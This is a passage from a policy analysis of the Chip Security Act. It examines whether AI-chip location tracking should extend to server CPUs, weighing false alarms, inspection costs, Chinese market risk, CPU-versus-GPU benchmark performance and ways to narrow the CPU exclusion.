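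False alarms are easier to justify when a large share of the alerts are real. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's report, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, or about 225,000 a year. If smugglers diverted that many from a yearly supply of 10 million accelerators, and a tracking system flagged all of them along with 1 percent of the rest, it would raise about 323,000 alerts, of which 70 percent would be real. If smugglers diverted one in 1,000 of 30 million server CPUs, the same system would raise about 330,000 alerts, of which 30,000, or roughly one in 11, would be real. The CPU diversion rate is a guess, and a skilled smuggler would avoid some alerts, but investigators would probably waste much more of their time on CPUs.

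Even the number of smuggled accelerators is uncertain. Reporters and prosecutors have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody knows whether 50 or 90 percent of smuggling remains hidden. The real total would be twice the detected amount in the first case and ten times in the second.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that tracking would heavily burden law-abiding American companies, which would have to install unproven systems and report false positives while smugglers worked around them. Hoefer is a government-relations strategist and gives no cost figures. The false-positive objection is much stronger for CPUs than for accelerators. The estimated 225,000 accelerators smuggled in an average year would be worth about $6.75 billion at $30,000 each, so a $62.5 million tracking system would cost less than 1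 percent of their value.

### Inspections and who should report

CSET describes the cost of location checks for accelerators as "feasible but non-trivial". It judged tracking methods by their accuracy and security, and by whether regulators could verify the results and repeat the method. Only location checks based on reply times and physical inspections passed all four tests. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, satellite positioning and inventory software fell short, mainly on security. CSET then used more than 10 million simulated scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each of the two passing methods would detect and at what cost. According to Tavenner, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than location checks.

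Location checks would probably have a larger advantage over inspections for CPUs, because more organisations own CPUs and inspectors would have to visit each one. By Shavit's method, an inspector would sample about 230 chips at a site where 1 percent were missing. If exported accelerators were at 500 large sites, inspectors would need to examine 115,000 chips, which would take 115 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year each. Server CPUs at 20,000 sites would require 4.6 million examinations and 4,600 inspectors, although small sites would need fewer checks. The simulations covered accelerators, so they do not show how much a CPU system would detect.

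CSET still recommends inspections for following up leads, and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the limits of location checks. It wants BIS to let each company choose a method at first, then decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. The trial would also measure the false-alarm rate, which is missing from the table, and Congress could wait for that figure before deciding whether to add server CPUs.

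CSET also recommends that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times, and report any chip that is somewhere else. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. If every successive owner had to report instead, one dishonest reseller could interrupt the reporting. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmarks and the servers that receive reports.

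Making one central body responsible for tracking would be harder for CPUs than for AI chips, because Nvidia has relatively few large customers, whereas Intel and AMD sell through many distributors. That body would also have a list of server installations around the world, many of them unrelated to AI. Foreign governments might object to an American agency or company holding this list, and spies would want to steal it.

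### Sales to China and the CPU shortage

Losing Chinese customers is a larger risk for Intel and AMD than the cost of running a tracking system. Intel earned 29 percent of its 2024 revenue in China, about $15.5 billion, up from the 27 percent that CSET cited for 2023. AMD earned 24 percent of its 2024 revenue there, about $6.2 billion. Both companies count all their products and assign revenue by the customer's billing address, so these figures include processors that Chinese factories install in PCs for sale elsewhere. Losing 1 percent of this combined revenue would cost the companies about $217 million a year, more than the table's first-year cost for tracking server CPUs.

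Chinese customers can already buy processors from suppliers other than Intel and AMD, including Huawei. Hygon makes server processors based on a design it licensed through a joint venture with AMD, so they can run much of the software written for Intel and AMD chips. Loongson uses its own instruction set, so programs usually need new versions to run on its chips. China's government had also begun steering its agencies towards domestic processors by the end of 2023, before the Chip Security Act was introduced. Intel and AMD could therefore lose sales in China even without a tracking rule, which would make it difficult to tell how much of any loss the rule had caused. American restrictions on advanced chipmaking also limit how quickly Chinese designers could replace imports.

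Server CPUs were in short supply in 2026, after Intel had warned in October 2025 that it could not meet demand. In the short run, a shortage makes it harder for customers to switch suppliers, since other suppliers may not have chips to sell either. But buyers who wait months for a Xeon have more reason to test a Chinese alternative, and those who move their software to one are less likely to switch back. A shortage also raises the price a smuggler can get for a diverted CPU. Any rule that held back shipments until manufacturers had tested new firmware would worsen the shortage, which is an argument for a long transition period.

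### Trust after the H20 dispute

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales weeks earlier. CSIS reports that the regulator cited claims from American experts that the chips could reveal a user's location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had any backdoor.

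CSIS treats the dispute as an early example of the backlash that built-in security features can cause. It is slightly different evidence, though, because the tracking rule was only a proposal, Nvidia denied that the H20 contained a tracking function, and nobody had shown that it did. If the suspicion was genuine, the proposal alone was enough to cause it. The Chinese government also had another reason to discourage purchases, since it was using American export controls to justify heavy investment in domestic chip companies.

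Transformer reports that Nvidia has the same worry about tracking as about backdoors, that foreign customers could trust it less and it could lose market share. The Semiconductor Industry Association and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to object to the bill's "burdensome" requirements and ask for a technical review first. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, replies that chip operators already collect more intrusive data, such as power use and temperature. This is a fairly good answer to the privacy objection, but it is less likely to reassure a foreign ministry worried about what a later American law might require the same software to do.

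CSIS compares the bill with two other cases in which buyers worried about American control. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet, partly because of its embedded software. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys officials could obtain to read private messages, and foreign companies responded by marketing alternatives. The Clipper chip was far more intrusive than a location check. The F-35 is a closer comparison, since those governments were worried about depending on another country's software.

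The trust problem would probably be worse for CPUs than for accelerators. A customer who distrusts a GPU can keep sensitive work off it, but almost everything a server does passes through its CPU. Leaving CPUs out of the bill protects Intel and AMD from a specific accusation, but it can't remove all suspicion. The Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body, called for a security review of Intel's products in October 2024, seven months before Cotton introduced the bill.

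### A rule for large server orders

A narrower rule would avoid most of these costs. It could apply only to server CPUs above the 3A090 speed thresholds, and only when one foreign customer bought at least 1,000 in a year. Suppose this covered 1 million CPUs a year. At the earlier rates, transfer reports and false alarms would cost $4 million, and firmware for ten lines of servers would add $10 million. The landmarks would add nothing because they would already be in place for accelerators. The total of $14 million is less than a tenth of the cost of tracking all server CPUs. It comes to $14 a chip, or 0.14 percent of the price of a $10,000 CPU.

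Home users and small businesses would not be affected. Most buyers would be cloud companies, universities and large firms, which usually already keep server inventories. Few lawful sales to China would change, because exporters must already notify BIS before sending the fastest of these CPUs there. Chinese buyers of ordinary Xeons might still fear that the United States would later lower the threshold.

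Smugglers could split a large order among several shell companies, each buying 999 CPUs. Officials would need to see resales as well as first sales to notice this. CNAS (2025) recommends that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and ownership transfers of controlled AI chips, and BIS could extend this to fast server CPUs. Dealers could still lie in the notices, but officials would have reason to investigate if several new companies ordered similar numbers of CPUs for the same address.

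Large orders might also allow a less intrusive check. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes machines in the same installation regularly confirming that they can still reach one another, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid an alert. This would suit CPUs because the servers in a cluster already exchange data constantly, and the owner would not have to let each processor contact a foreign landmark. The method would not detect a cluster that moved as a unit or was in the wrong country from the start, so an inspector would have to confirm the cluster's location at least once. Whether even $14 million a year would be worth spending depends on how much AI work a large cluster of untracked CPUs could do.

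## 2026: Whether untracked CPUs are a usable way round the controls

A cluster of server CPUs can do useful AI work, but on a standard test with a small language model, it took about 47 of them to match one recent Nvidia GPU. CPUs do better at running a large model for a handful of people, especially alongside one or two GPUs. Leaving CPUs out of the tracking bill therefore gives very little help to anyone trying to train a leading model, and somewhat more to anyone trying to run an existing one.

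### Speed on paper and in practice

The table compares Intel's Xeon 6980P, a 128-core server CPU, with Nvidia's B200, a data-centre GPU from the Blackwell generation. Most figures come from the manufacturers' specifications. The prices are round numbers for illustration, since large buyers negotiate their own prices.

| | Xeon 6980P | B200 | B200 ÷ Xeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 16-bit matrix arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 419 | 2,250 | 5 |
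| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 725, measured | 8,000 | 11 |
| Link to neighbouring chips (gigabytes per second) | 95, measured on an older Xeon | 1,800, both directions together | up to 19 |
| Power (watts) | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Assumed price | $10,000 | $30,000 | 3 |

The CPU's peak of about 419 trillion operations per second assumes that the matrix engine in each of its 128 cores performs 1,024 operations per cycle at 3.2 GHz, the speed Intel lists with all cores busy. Judged by peak speed, the Xeon looks fairly good value, with about a fifth of the GPU's speed for a third of the price.

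CPUs fall much further short of their peak speeds than this comparison allows. *CoX-MoE* (2026) gives a peak of about 144 trillion operations per second for a Sapphire Rapids Xeon, the first generation with AMX. *DualPace* (2026) cites measurements of only 20 trillion for that generation and 40 trillion for Granite Rapids, the generation of the 6980P. The Sapphire Rapids figures may be for different Xeon models, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. Accelerators also fall short of their peaks. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations per second in independent tests, less than half its advertised 1,307 trillion, because its software was immature. That is still more than 15 times the Granite Rapids measurement.

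Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory, often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is generating an answer. This is one reason TPP, the export-control score, overstates how useful CPUs are for running language models. By CSET's method, the Xeon 6980P scores about 6,700, while the H20, the GPU that Nvidia designed for China, scores 2,368. But the H20 can read about 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, more than five times as much as the Xeon, and engineers would nearly always prefer it for running a language model.

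Links between CPUs are slow as well. In *HiNa-MoE*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how fast one CPU could read memory attached to another. In a server with two Xeon 6430s, the rate was 95 gigabytes per second, compared with 234 from the CPU's own memory. In a four-CPU server, it was 32, compared with 158. Adding CPUs therefore increases total computing power less than proportionally, unless programmers keep each CPU's data in its own memory.

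### How many CPUs would match 1,000 GPUs

Whether untracked CPUs are a usable way round the controls depends on what the buyer needs. The best direct evidence comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies run the same models under common rules. In Lenovo Press' *SR650 V4 Scalable Enterprise AI Performance in MLPerf 6.0* (2026), a server with two Xeon 6787P CPUs and no GPU ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at 776 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists 18,370 tokens per second for a single GPU on the same model in the previous round. The GPU was therefore about as fast as 24 of the servers, or 47 CPUs.

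| What the CPUs have to match | CPUs needed | Assumed price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed of 1,000 B200s | 5,400 | $54 million | 2.7 megawatts |
| Memory bandwidth of 1,000 B200s | 11,000 | $110 million | 5.5 megawatts |
| Measured speed of 1,000 Nvidia GPUs on Llama 3.1 8B | 47,300 | $473 million | 16.6 megawatts |
| *For comparison: 1,000 B200s* | | *$30 million* | *1 megawatt* |

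These totals leave out memory, networking and cooling. The last CPU row uses the 6787P, which draws 350 watts and has 86 cores. The 6980P has about 50% more cores and about twice the memory bandwidth, so perhaps 23,000 to 32,000 of them would be enough, but they would still cost at least seven times as much as the GPUs.

Both companies chose and tuned their own entries, so neither result is typical of what an ordinary customer would get. The gap has probably grown slightly since. Lambda, an American cloud company, reports that better software alone made eight B200s up to 9 percent faster than the best result in the previous round.

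Replacing accelerators with CPUs becomes much less practical at the scale of actual smuggling. If smugglers took 225,000 accelerators a year to China, as the estimate behind CSET's work implies, matching them at 47 CPUs to one would take 10.6 million CPUs, over a third of the server CPUs shipped worldwide in a year. Most smuggled chips were older than Blackwell, however. Nvidia found eight Blackwell GPUs about three times as fast as eight H200s, its previous generation, on a larger Llama model. If the smuggled chips were as fast as the H200, matching them would take about 3.6 million CPUs, still 12 percent of a year's world shipments.

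A smaller cluster is possible, but it would probably fall below the scale that researchers worry about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. The definition covers equivalent computing power even if it is spread over many sites, so a big enough group of CPUs would qualify. Matching 3,000 current GPUs on the Llama test would take about 142,000 CPUs, drawing 50 megawatts before cooling.

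### Training

Training is the weakest case for CPUs because it keeps the arithmetic units busy and makes the chips exchange data constantly. The largest run in Shavit's inspection table, at 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, would occupy 4,030 H100s for a year at their peak speed. At the measured Granite Rapids speed of 40 trillion operations per second, it would take

1.27 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹³ × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 100,000 CPUs for a year

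The CPUs would cost about $1 billion and draw 50 megawatts. The H100s would not reach their peak speed either, but about 8,000 of them would be enough even at half that speed, and would cost roughly $240 million.

This calculation assumes that the CPUs lose no time communicating. In a common training method, each chip works on different examples, and then all the chips average their proposed changes to the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, those changes total 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and the usual averaging method has each chip send nearly twice that. Sending 280 gigabytes takes about 0.3 seconds over a B200's links and 5.6 seconds over a 400-gigabit network connection. GPU clusters also use network connections between racks, but dozens of GPUs in one rack can combine their results over the fast links first. A CPU cluster would have many more machines to connect and would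 depend on the network for almost all communication.

Engineers can reduce the traffic by averaging less often, though this makes the result somewhat worse. A few hundred CPUs could plausibly fine-tune an existing model, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch, or train a small model for a particular job. About 250 CPUs could train GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, in a year if each sustained 40 trillion operations per second. But CPUs would be an extremely expensive way to train a competitive model in 2026.

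### Running finished models

Inference suits CPUs better because server CPUs can hold very large models in ordinary memory. The most impressive results are in LMSYS's *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel Xeon 6 CPU* (2025), in which Intel engineers ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion weights, on two Xeon 6980Ps without a GPU. They say a model of this size normally needs eight or 16 high-end accelerators, mainly for their memory.

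ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, ran the same model on two of AMD's largest EPYC CPUs and got far lower speeds. The table shows these tests beside Lenovo's. The single-request speeds for Intel's tests come from the average time between tokens.

| Model | CPUs | Requests at once | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B, 8-bit | 2 × Xeon 6980P | 1 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, 8-bit | 2 × Xeon 6980P | 1 | 19.3 |
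| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 70B, 8-bit | 2 × Xeon 6980P | 1 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 16-bit | 1 × Xeon 6980P | 1 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B, 16-bit | 2 × EPYC 9965 | Not given | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 × Xeon 6787P | Many, processed in bulk | 776 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 × Xeon 6787P | Many, arriving over time | 282 |

DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, ran slightly faster than the 70-billion-weight model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its weights into groups called experts and uses only some of them for each token. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the number of active weights as 37 billion. At 8 bits each, the CPUs have to read 37 gigabytes per token, which takes at least 26 milliseconds at the 1.45 terabytes per second that Intel's engineers achieved with two CPUs. The 70-billion-weight model needs at least 48 milliseconds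 because it uses all its weights for every token. The actual times were longer, at 68 and 77 milliseconds, because the processors also have other work to do.

This explains why the popularity of mixture-of-experts models helps CPUs. It also helps explain ServeTheHome's result, since 16-bit weights take twice as long to read as 8-bit ones, and AMD's CPUs had no matrix engine. Software made a large difference too. Intel's engineers ran the 8-bit DeepSeek model 2.5 times as fast as llama.cpp, a popular free program for running models, did on the same machine.

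At 14.7 tokens per second, text appears faster than most people read, but DeepSeek-R1 writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost six minutes. A company with thousands of users would also need many servers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports that DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 tokens per second from each Nvidia H800, a GPU Nvidia made for China. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* gives 2,494,310 tokens per second for 288 newer GPUs, or about 8,700 each. These GPUs were serving many requests at once. The Xeons would also produce more in total that way, so dividing the GPU figures by 14.7 would exaggerate the difference.

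Lenovo Press' *Power Efficient LLM Inference with Intel Xeon 6 Processors* (2026) shows how CPU servers perform as more people use them. With one to eight users, Llama 3.1 8B produced almost 30 tokens per second for each user on the faster processors and began answering within 0.2 seconds. With 128 users, the wait for an answer to begin grew to about two seconds on those processors and 4.8 seconds on a smaller 32-core processor. Lenovo sells these servers, but the results support its main claim that a company can run a small model for a department without buying a GPU.

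Matrix engines help least when a server has few users. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that AMX improved speed at 16-bit precision by only 1 to 4 percent for the smallest batches of requests, but by hundreds of percent for large ones. With a single request, memory speed limits performance.

### CPUs paired with a few GPUs

Many organisations would get better results by adding one or two GPUs to a CPU server. The CPU keeps most of the weights in its large memory, while the GPU handles the parts of the model that need less memory and more arithmetic. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) uses two AMD EPYC 9355 CPUs and two Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards to run DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2, both very large Chinese models. The cards have 64 gigabytes of memory in total, and the CPUs have 1,150.

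The CPU does its share of the arithmetic because moving weights to the GPU takes too long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (2024) illustrates this with a Llama model that needs about 130 gigabytes, run on an H100 GPU that has 80. The H100 copied data from ordinary memory at about 52 gigabytes per second, so fetching the 50 gigabytes that didn't fit would take almost a second for each pass through the model. With a slower type of memory attachment, copying was 2.8 times slower and the model ran 2.7 times slower, which suggests that copying took up almost all of the running time.

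Yang and colleagues improved the CPU's side of this arrangement. On two Xeon 6430s and an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, their software generated answers 1.22 times as fast on average as KTransformers, a leading program for such machines. A version that also scheduled work on the GPU processed long prompts for a 57-billion-weight model at about 2,100 tokens per second, so a 32,000-token document would take around 15 seconds. Adding GPUs to servers like these mainly helps with long prompts, which need a lot of arithmetic before the answer begins. The team works at the National University of Defense Technology, so researchers at a Chinese military university already know how to use AMX well.

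Under Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, a machine like the one with two RTX 5090s would contain no tracked chip. The amendment excludes its CPUs by name and its graphics cards because Nvidia sells them for gaming, though BIS's separate licence rules can still apply to fast gaming cards. This is the clearest gap in the tracking system, but tracking the CPUs would still leave the graphics cards untracked. A machine that serves a few people is also a much smaller concern than a cluster that serves a country.

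### Whether CPUs free accelerators for training

CSET's best argument against exempting CPUs is that China could use them for inference and free its accelerators for training. How much this would help China depends on how many accelerators the CPUs could replace.

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators as fast as the H200 and uses 90 percent of them for inference, the share Amazon's cloud division estimated for its own AI work. Moving a tenth of that inference to CPUs would free 9,000 accelerators and raise the number available for training from 10,000 to 19,000. Replacing those 9,000 accelerators would take about 142,000 CPUs at the speed measured on Llama 3.1 8B, adjusted for the slower GPU.

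New CPUs at that scale would cost around $1.4 billion, over five times the price of 9,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. But a Chinese company may be unable to buy the accelerators legally, and it may already own CPUs that are idle at night. If it had a million suitable server CPUs and could use a tenth of their capacity, it could free about 6,300 of these accelerators for the cost of electricity and engineering. That would be worthwhile for one company, but small compared with the 572,000 accelerators that Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026, which are a more obvious substitute for Nvidia's chips.

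Some of the GPUs freed by moving inference to CPUs would not be useful for training. The H20, for example, has plenty of memory bandwidth but relatively slow arithmetic, so it is good for inference and poor for training. A company would gain most by moving inference off its fastest GPUs, but replacing those would take the most CPUs. Large reasoning models with many users are also the hardest to move, so CPUs would mostly take over small models and jobs that can run overnight.

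The larger problem with using CSET's substitution argument to justify tracking CPUs is that tracking would barely affect substitution. American companies can lawfully sell China most server CPUs without a licence, so tracking would only reveal diversion of the few models above the 3A090 thresholds. The argument applies better to the export thresholds, where CSET used it, than to the Chip Security Act.

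### Whether the gap is closing

CPUs are improving quickly, but accelerators have improved faster. Intel reported that Xeon 6 processors were on average 1.9 times as fast as the previous generation in MLPerf, while Nvidia's Blackwell was about three times as fast as the H200 on a Llama model. If both companies repeated those gains, one GPU would match about 75 CPUs after another generation, up from 47. The gains come from different tests and the CPU figure is an average, so the widening gap is more certain than the figure of 75.

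Nvidia's GPUs have also become faster between generations. Nvidia reported that a rack of Blackwell Ultra GPUs ran DeepSeek-R1 45 percent faster than the original Blackwell version. It also reported that its per-GPU record on that model was 5,842 tokens per second in the 2025 benchmark round. The figure of about 8,700 from the April 2026 round is almost 50 percent higher.

Announced products point the same way on memory bandwidth:

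- AMD said in 2025 that its Venice server CPU, planned for 2026, would reach 1.6 terabytes per second, roughly twice the Xeon 6980P's theoretical rate.
- Nvidia's Vera CPU, which accompanies its newest GPUs, has 1.2 terabytes per second.
- Intel is focusing its next Xeon, Diamond Rapids, on a version with 16 memory channels, up from 12 in the 6980P.
- Nvidia announced 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, the GPU that follows Blackwell, up from 8.

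Matrix engines are also spreading. In October 2025 Intel and AMD announced a common set of matrix instructions for their processors, which could bring matrix engines to AMD's server CPUs. Arm already has a matrix extension, SME, but Yang and colleagues note that server CPUs do not yet widely use it. Within a few years it may therefore be hard to buy a server CPU without a matrix engine, and a rule covering every CPU that has one would apply to nearly the whole market.

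CPUs will eventually be as fast as today's GPUs, even if they never catch up with new ones. At 1.9 times per generation, a CPU would need six generations to close a 47-fold gap. Intel claims gains of up to 17 times over four years of MLPerf results. At that rate, closing the gap would take between five and six years, but the claim is a best case that includes the one-time benefit of adding AMX. A government that wants to keep China behind the leading developers can mostly ignore this, because the leaders will have better chips by that time. But if a certain level of AI is dangerous whoever reaches it, a CPU as fast as a B200 matters in 2032 even if the B200 is considered slow by then.

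### Products on the border

Some products are hard to classify as CPUs or GPUs, but Nvidia's GH200 is a fairly easy case. It joins an Arm-based CPU to a GPU closely related to the H100 on one module. The controls would cover that GPU if Nvidia sold it alone, and it is still a GPU when attached to a CPU.

AMD's MI300A is a little harder to classify because it combines 24 CPU cores and a large GPU that share memory in one package. CSET classifies mixed products by their key processor, the part that performs the most AI operations per second. The MI300A is a GPU by that test and would stay covered. Commerce could use the same test to decide which products are "similar" to GPUs, and that would settle whether most packages combining CPUs and GPUs are covered.

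The test gives a less sensible result for Tachyum's Prodigy. Its matrix processors are inside its CPU cores, so its key processor is a CPU, and Huizenga's amendment would exclude it no matter how fast it was. Few customers own Prodigy, so it is not much of a loophole yet, but it shows that the exclusion depends more on how a designer arranges the circuits than on what the chip can do.

Commerce could instead interpret "similar" as similar in AI performance. Prodigy would then be covered, but so might the Xeon 6980P, whose TPP is almost three times that of the H20, and that would undo much of the exclusion. Commerce would more likely look at the product's purpose, and another part of the amendment gives this reading some support. According to Huizenga, the text does not direct Commerce to require tracking for products not designed or marketed for AI data centres. An ordinary Xeon could reasonably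 claim that protection even without the CPU exclusion, but a processor whose maker advertises it as a replacement for AI chips could not.

Memory may create harder cases than matrix engines. Intel's Xeon Max, introduced in 2023, has high-bandwidth memory but is plainly a CPU. If designers gave later server CPUs much more of this memory, they would remove the main obstacle to using them for inference, and the chips would still be classified as CPUs. Designers would have commercial reasons to do this, although the memory is expensive and GPU makers already compete for the supply.

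A designer is unlikely to pay for a new chip of this kind just to avoid tracking. The exclusion is more likely to let through a product that companies were going to build anyway.

### Ways to narrow the exclusion

Congress could limit the exclusion to CPUs below a certain throughput. A TPP limit would be simple because exporters already calculate the score for chips near the thresholds. It would also stop a product like Prodigy from avoiding tracking just because it is called a CPU. But a limit of 4,800, the main 3A090 threshold, would cover the 6980P at a clock speed of 3.2 GHz and exempt it at its base speed of 2 GHz, where it scores about 4,200. A TPP limit would also treat the 6980P as a more serious concern than the H20, although the H20 is the greater concern for inference.

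A limit based on measured speed would be more accurate, but software keeps changing how fast a chip runs. On the 8-bit version of Qwen3 235B, the Xeons ran about four times as fast with Intel's software as with llama.cpp, so a CPU could be below the limit when it left the factory and above it a year later. Similarly, Baker and colleagues avoid defining large-scale computing by today's leading chips because future consumer products may have today's industrial computing power. A fixed limit would gradually cover ordinary servers, as the MTOPS limits did in the 1990s. A limit tied to the speed of current accelerators would avoid this, but on present trends no ordinary CPU would ever reach it.

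Reporting large orders of server CPUs would target quantity instead of speed. The measurements suggest that an order of 1,000, the size considered earlier, is too small to matter much, because it matches only about 21 GPUs on the Llama test. A threshold of 10,000 would match about 210. The best objection is that an order's size is weak evidence of its purpose. Cloud companies buy CPUs in these quantities for websites and databases, and many CPUs go into servers with GPUs. Intel says that Xeons were the host processors in over half of the MLPerf submissions in April 2026. With a small staff, BIS would have to find the unusual orders among many reports of ordinary ones. The reports would be more useful if they also gave the amount of memory and the number of accelerators in each server, since a large order of CPU-only servers with unusually fast memory would stand out.

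Periodic review is the cheapest option and fits the evidence best. Huizenga's amendment already requires Commerce to assess improvements to tracking methods within two years of the law's passage, then annually for three more years. Congress could add a comparison of server CPUs with accelerators, using public benchmarks of both training and inference, and let Commerce track a particular CPU if its performance came close enough to that of accelerators. The last review would be due about five years after the law passed, close to the earliest date when CPUs would match the B200 under Intel's best-case growth, so the reviews should probably continue for longer.

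Intel and AMD could reasonably object that a review that could add CPUs would create the uncertainty CSET warned about. A Chinese bank choosing a processor for the next ten years might prefer a domestic one if an American official could start tracking its servers at any annual review. Congress could reduce that risk by applying changes only to future models and giving several years' notice. Those limits would slow the response to a sudden improvement in CPUs, but the current gap is wide enough that a few years' delay would probably do little harm.
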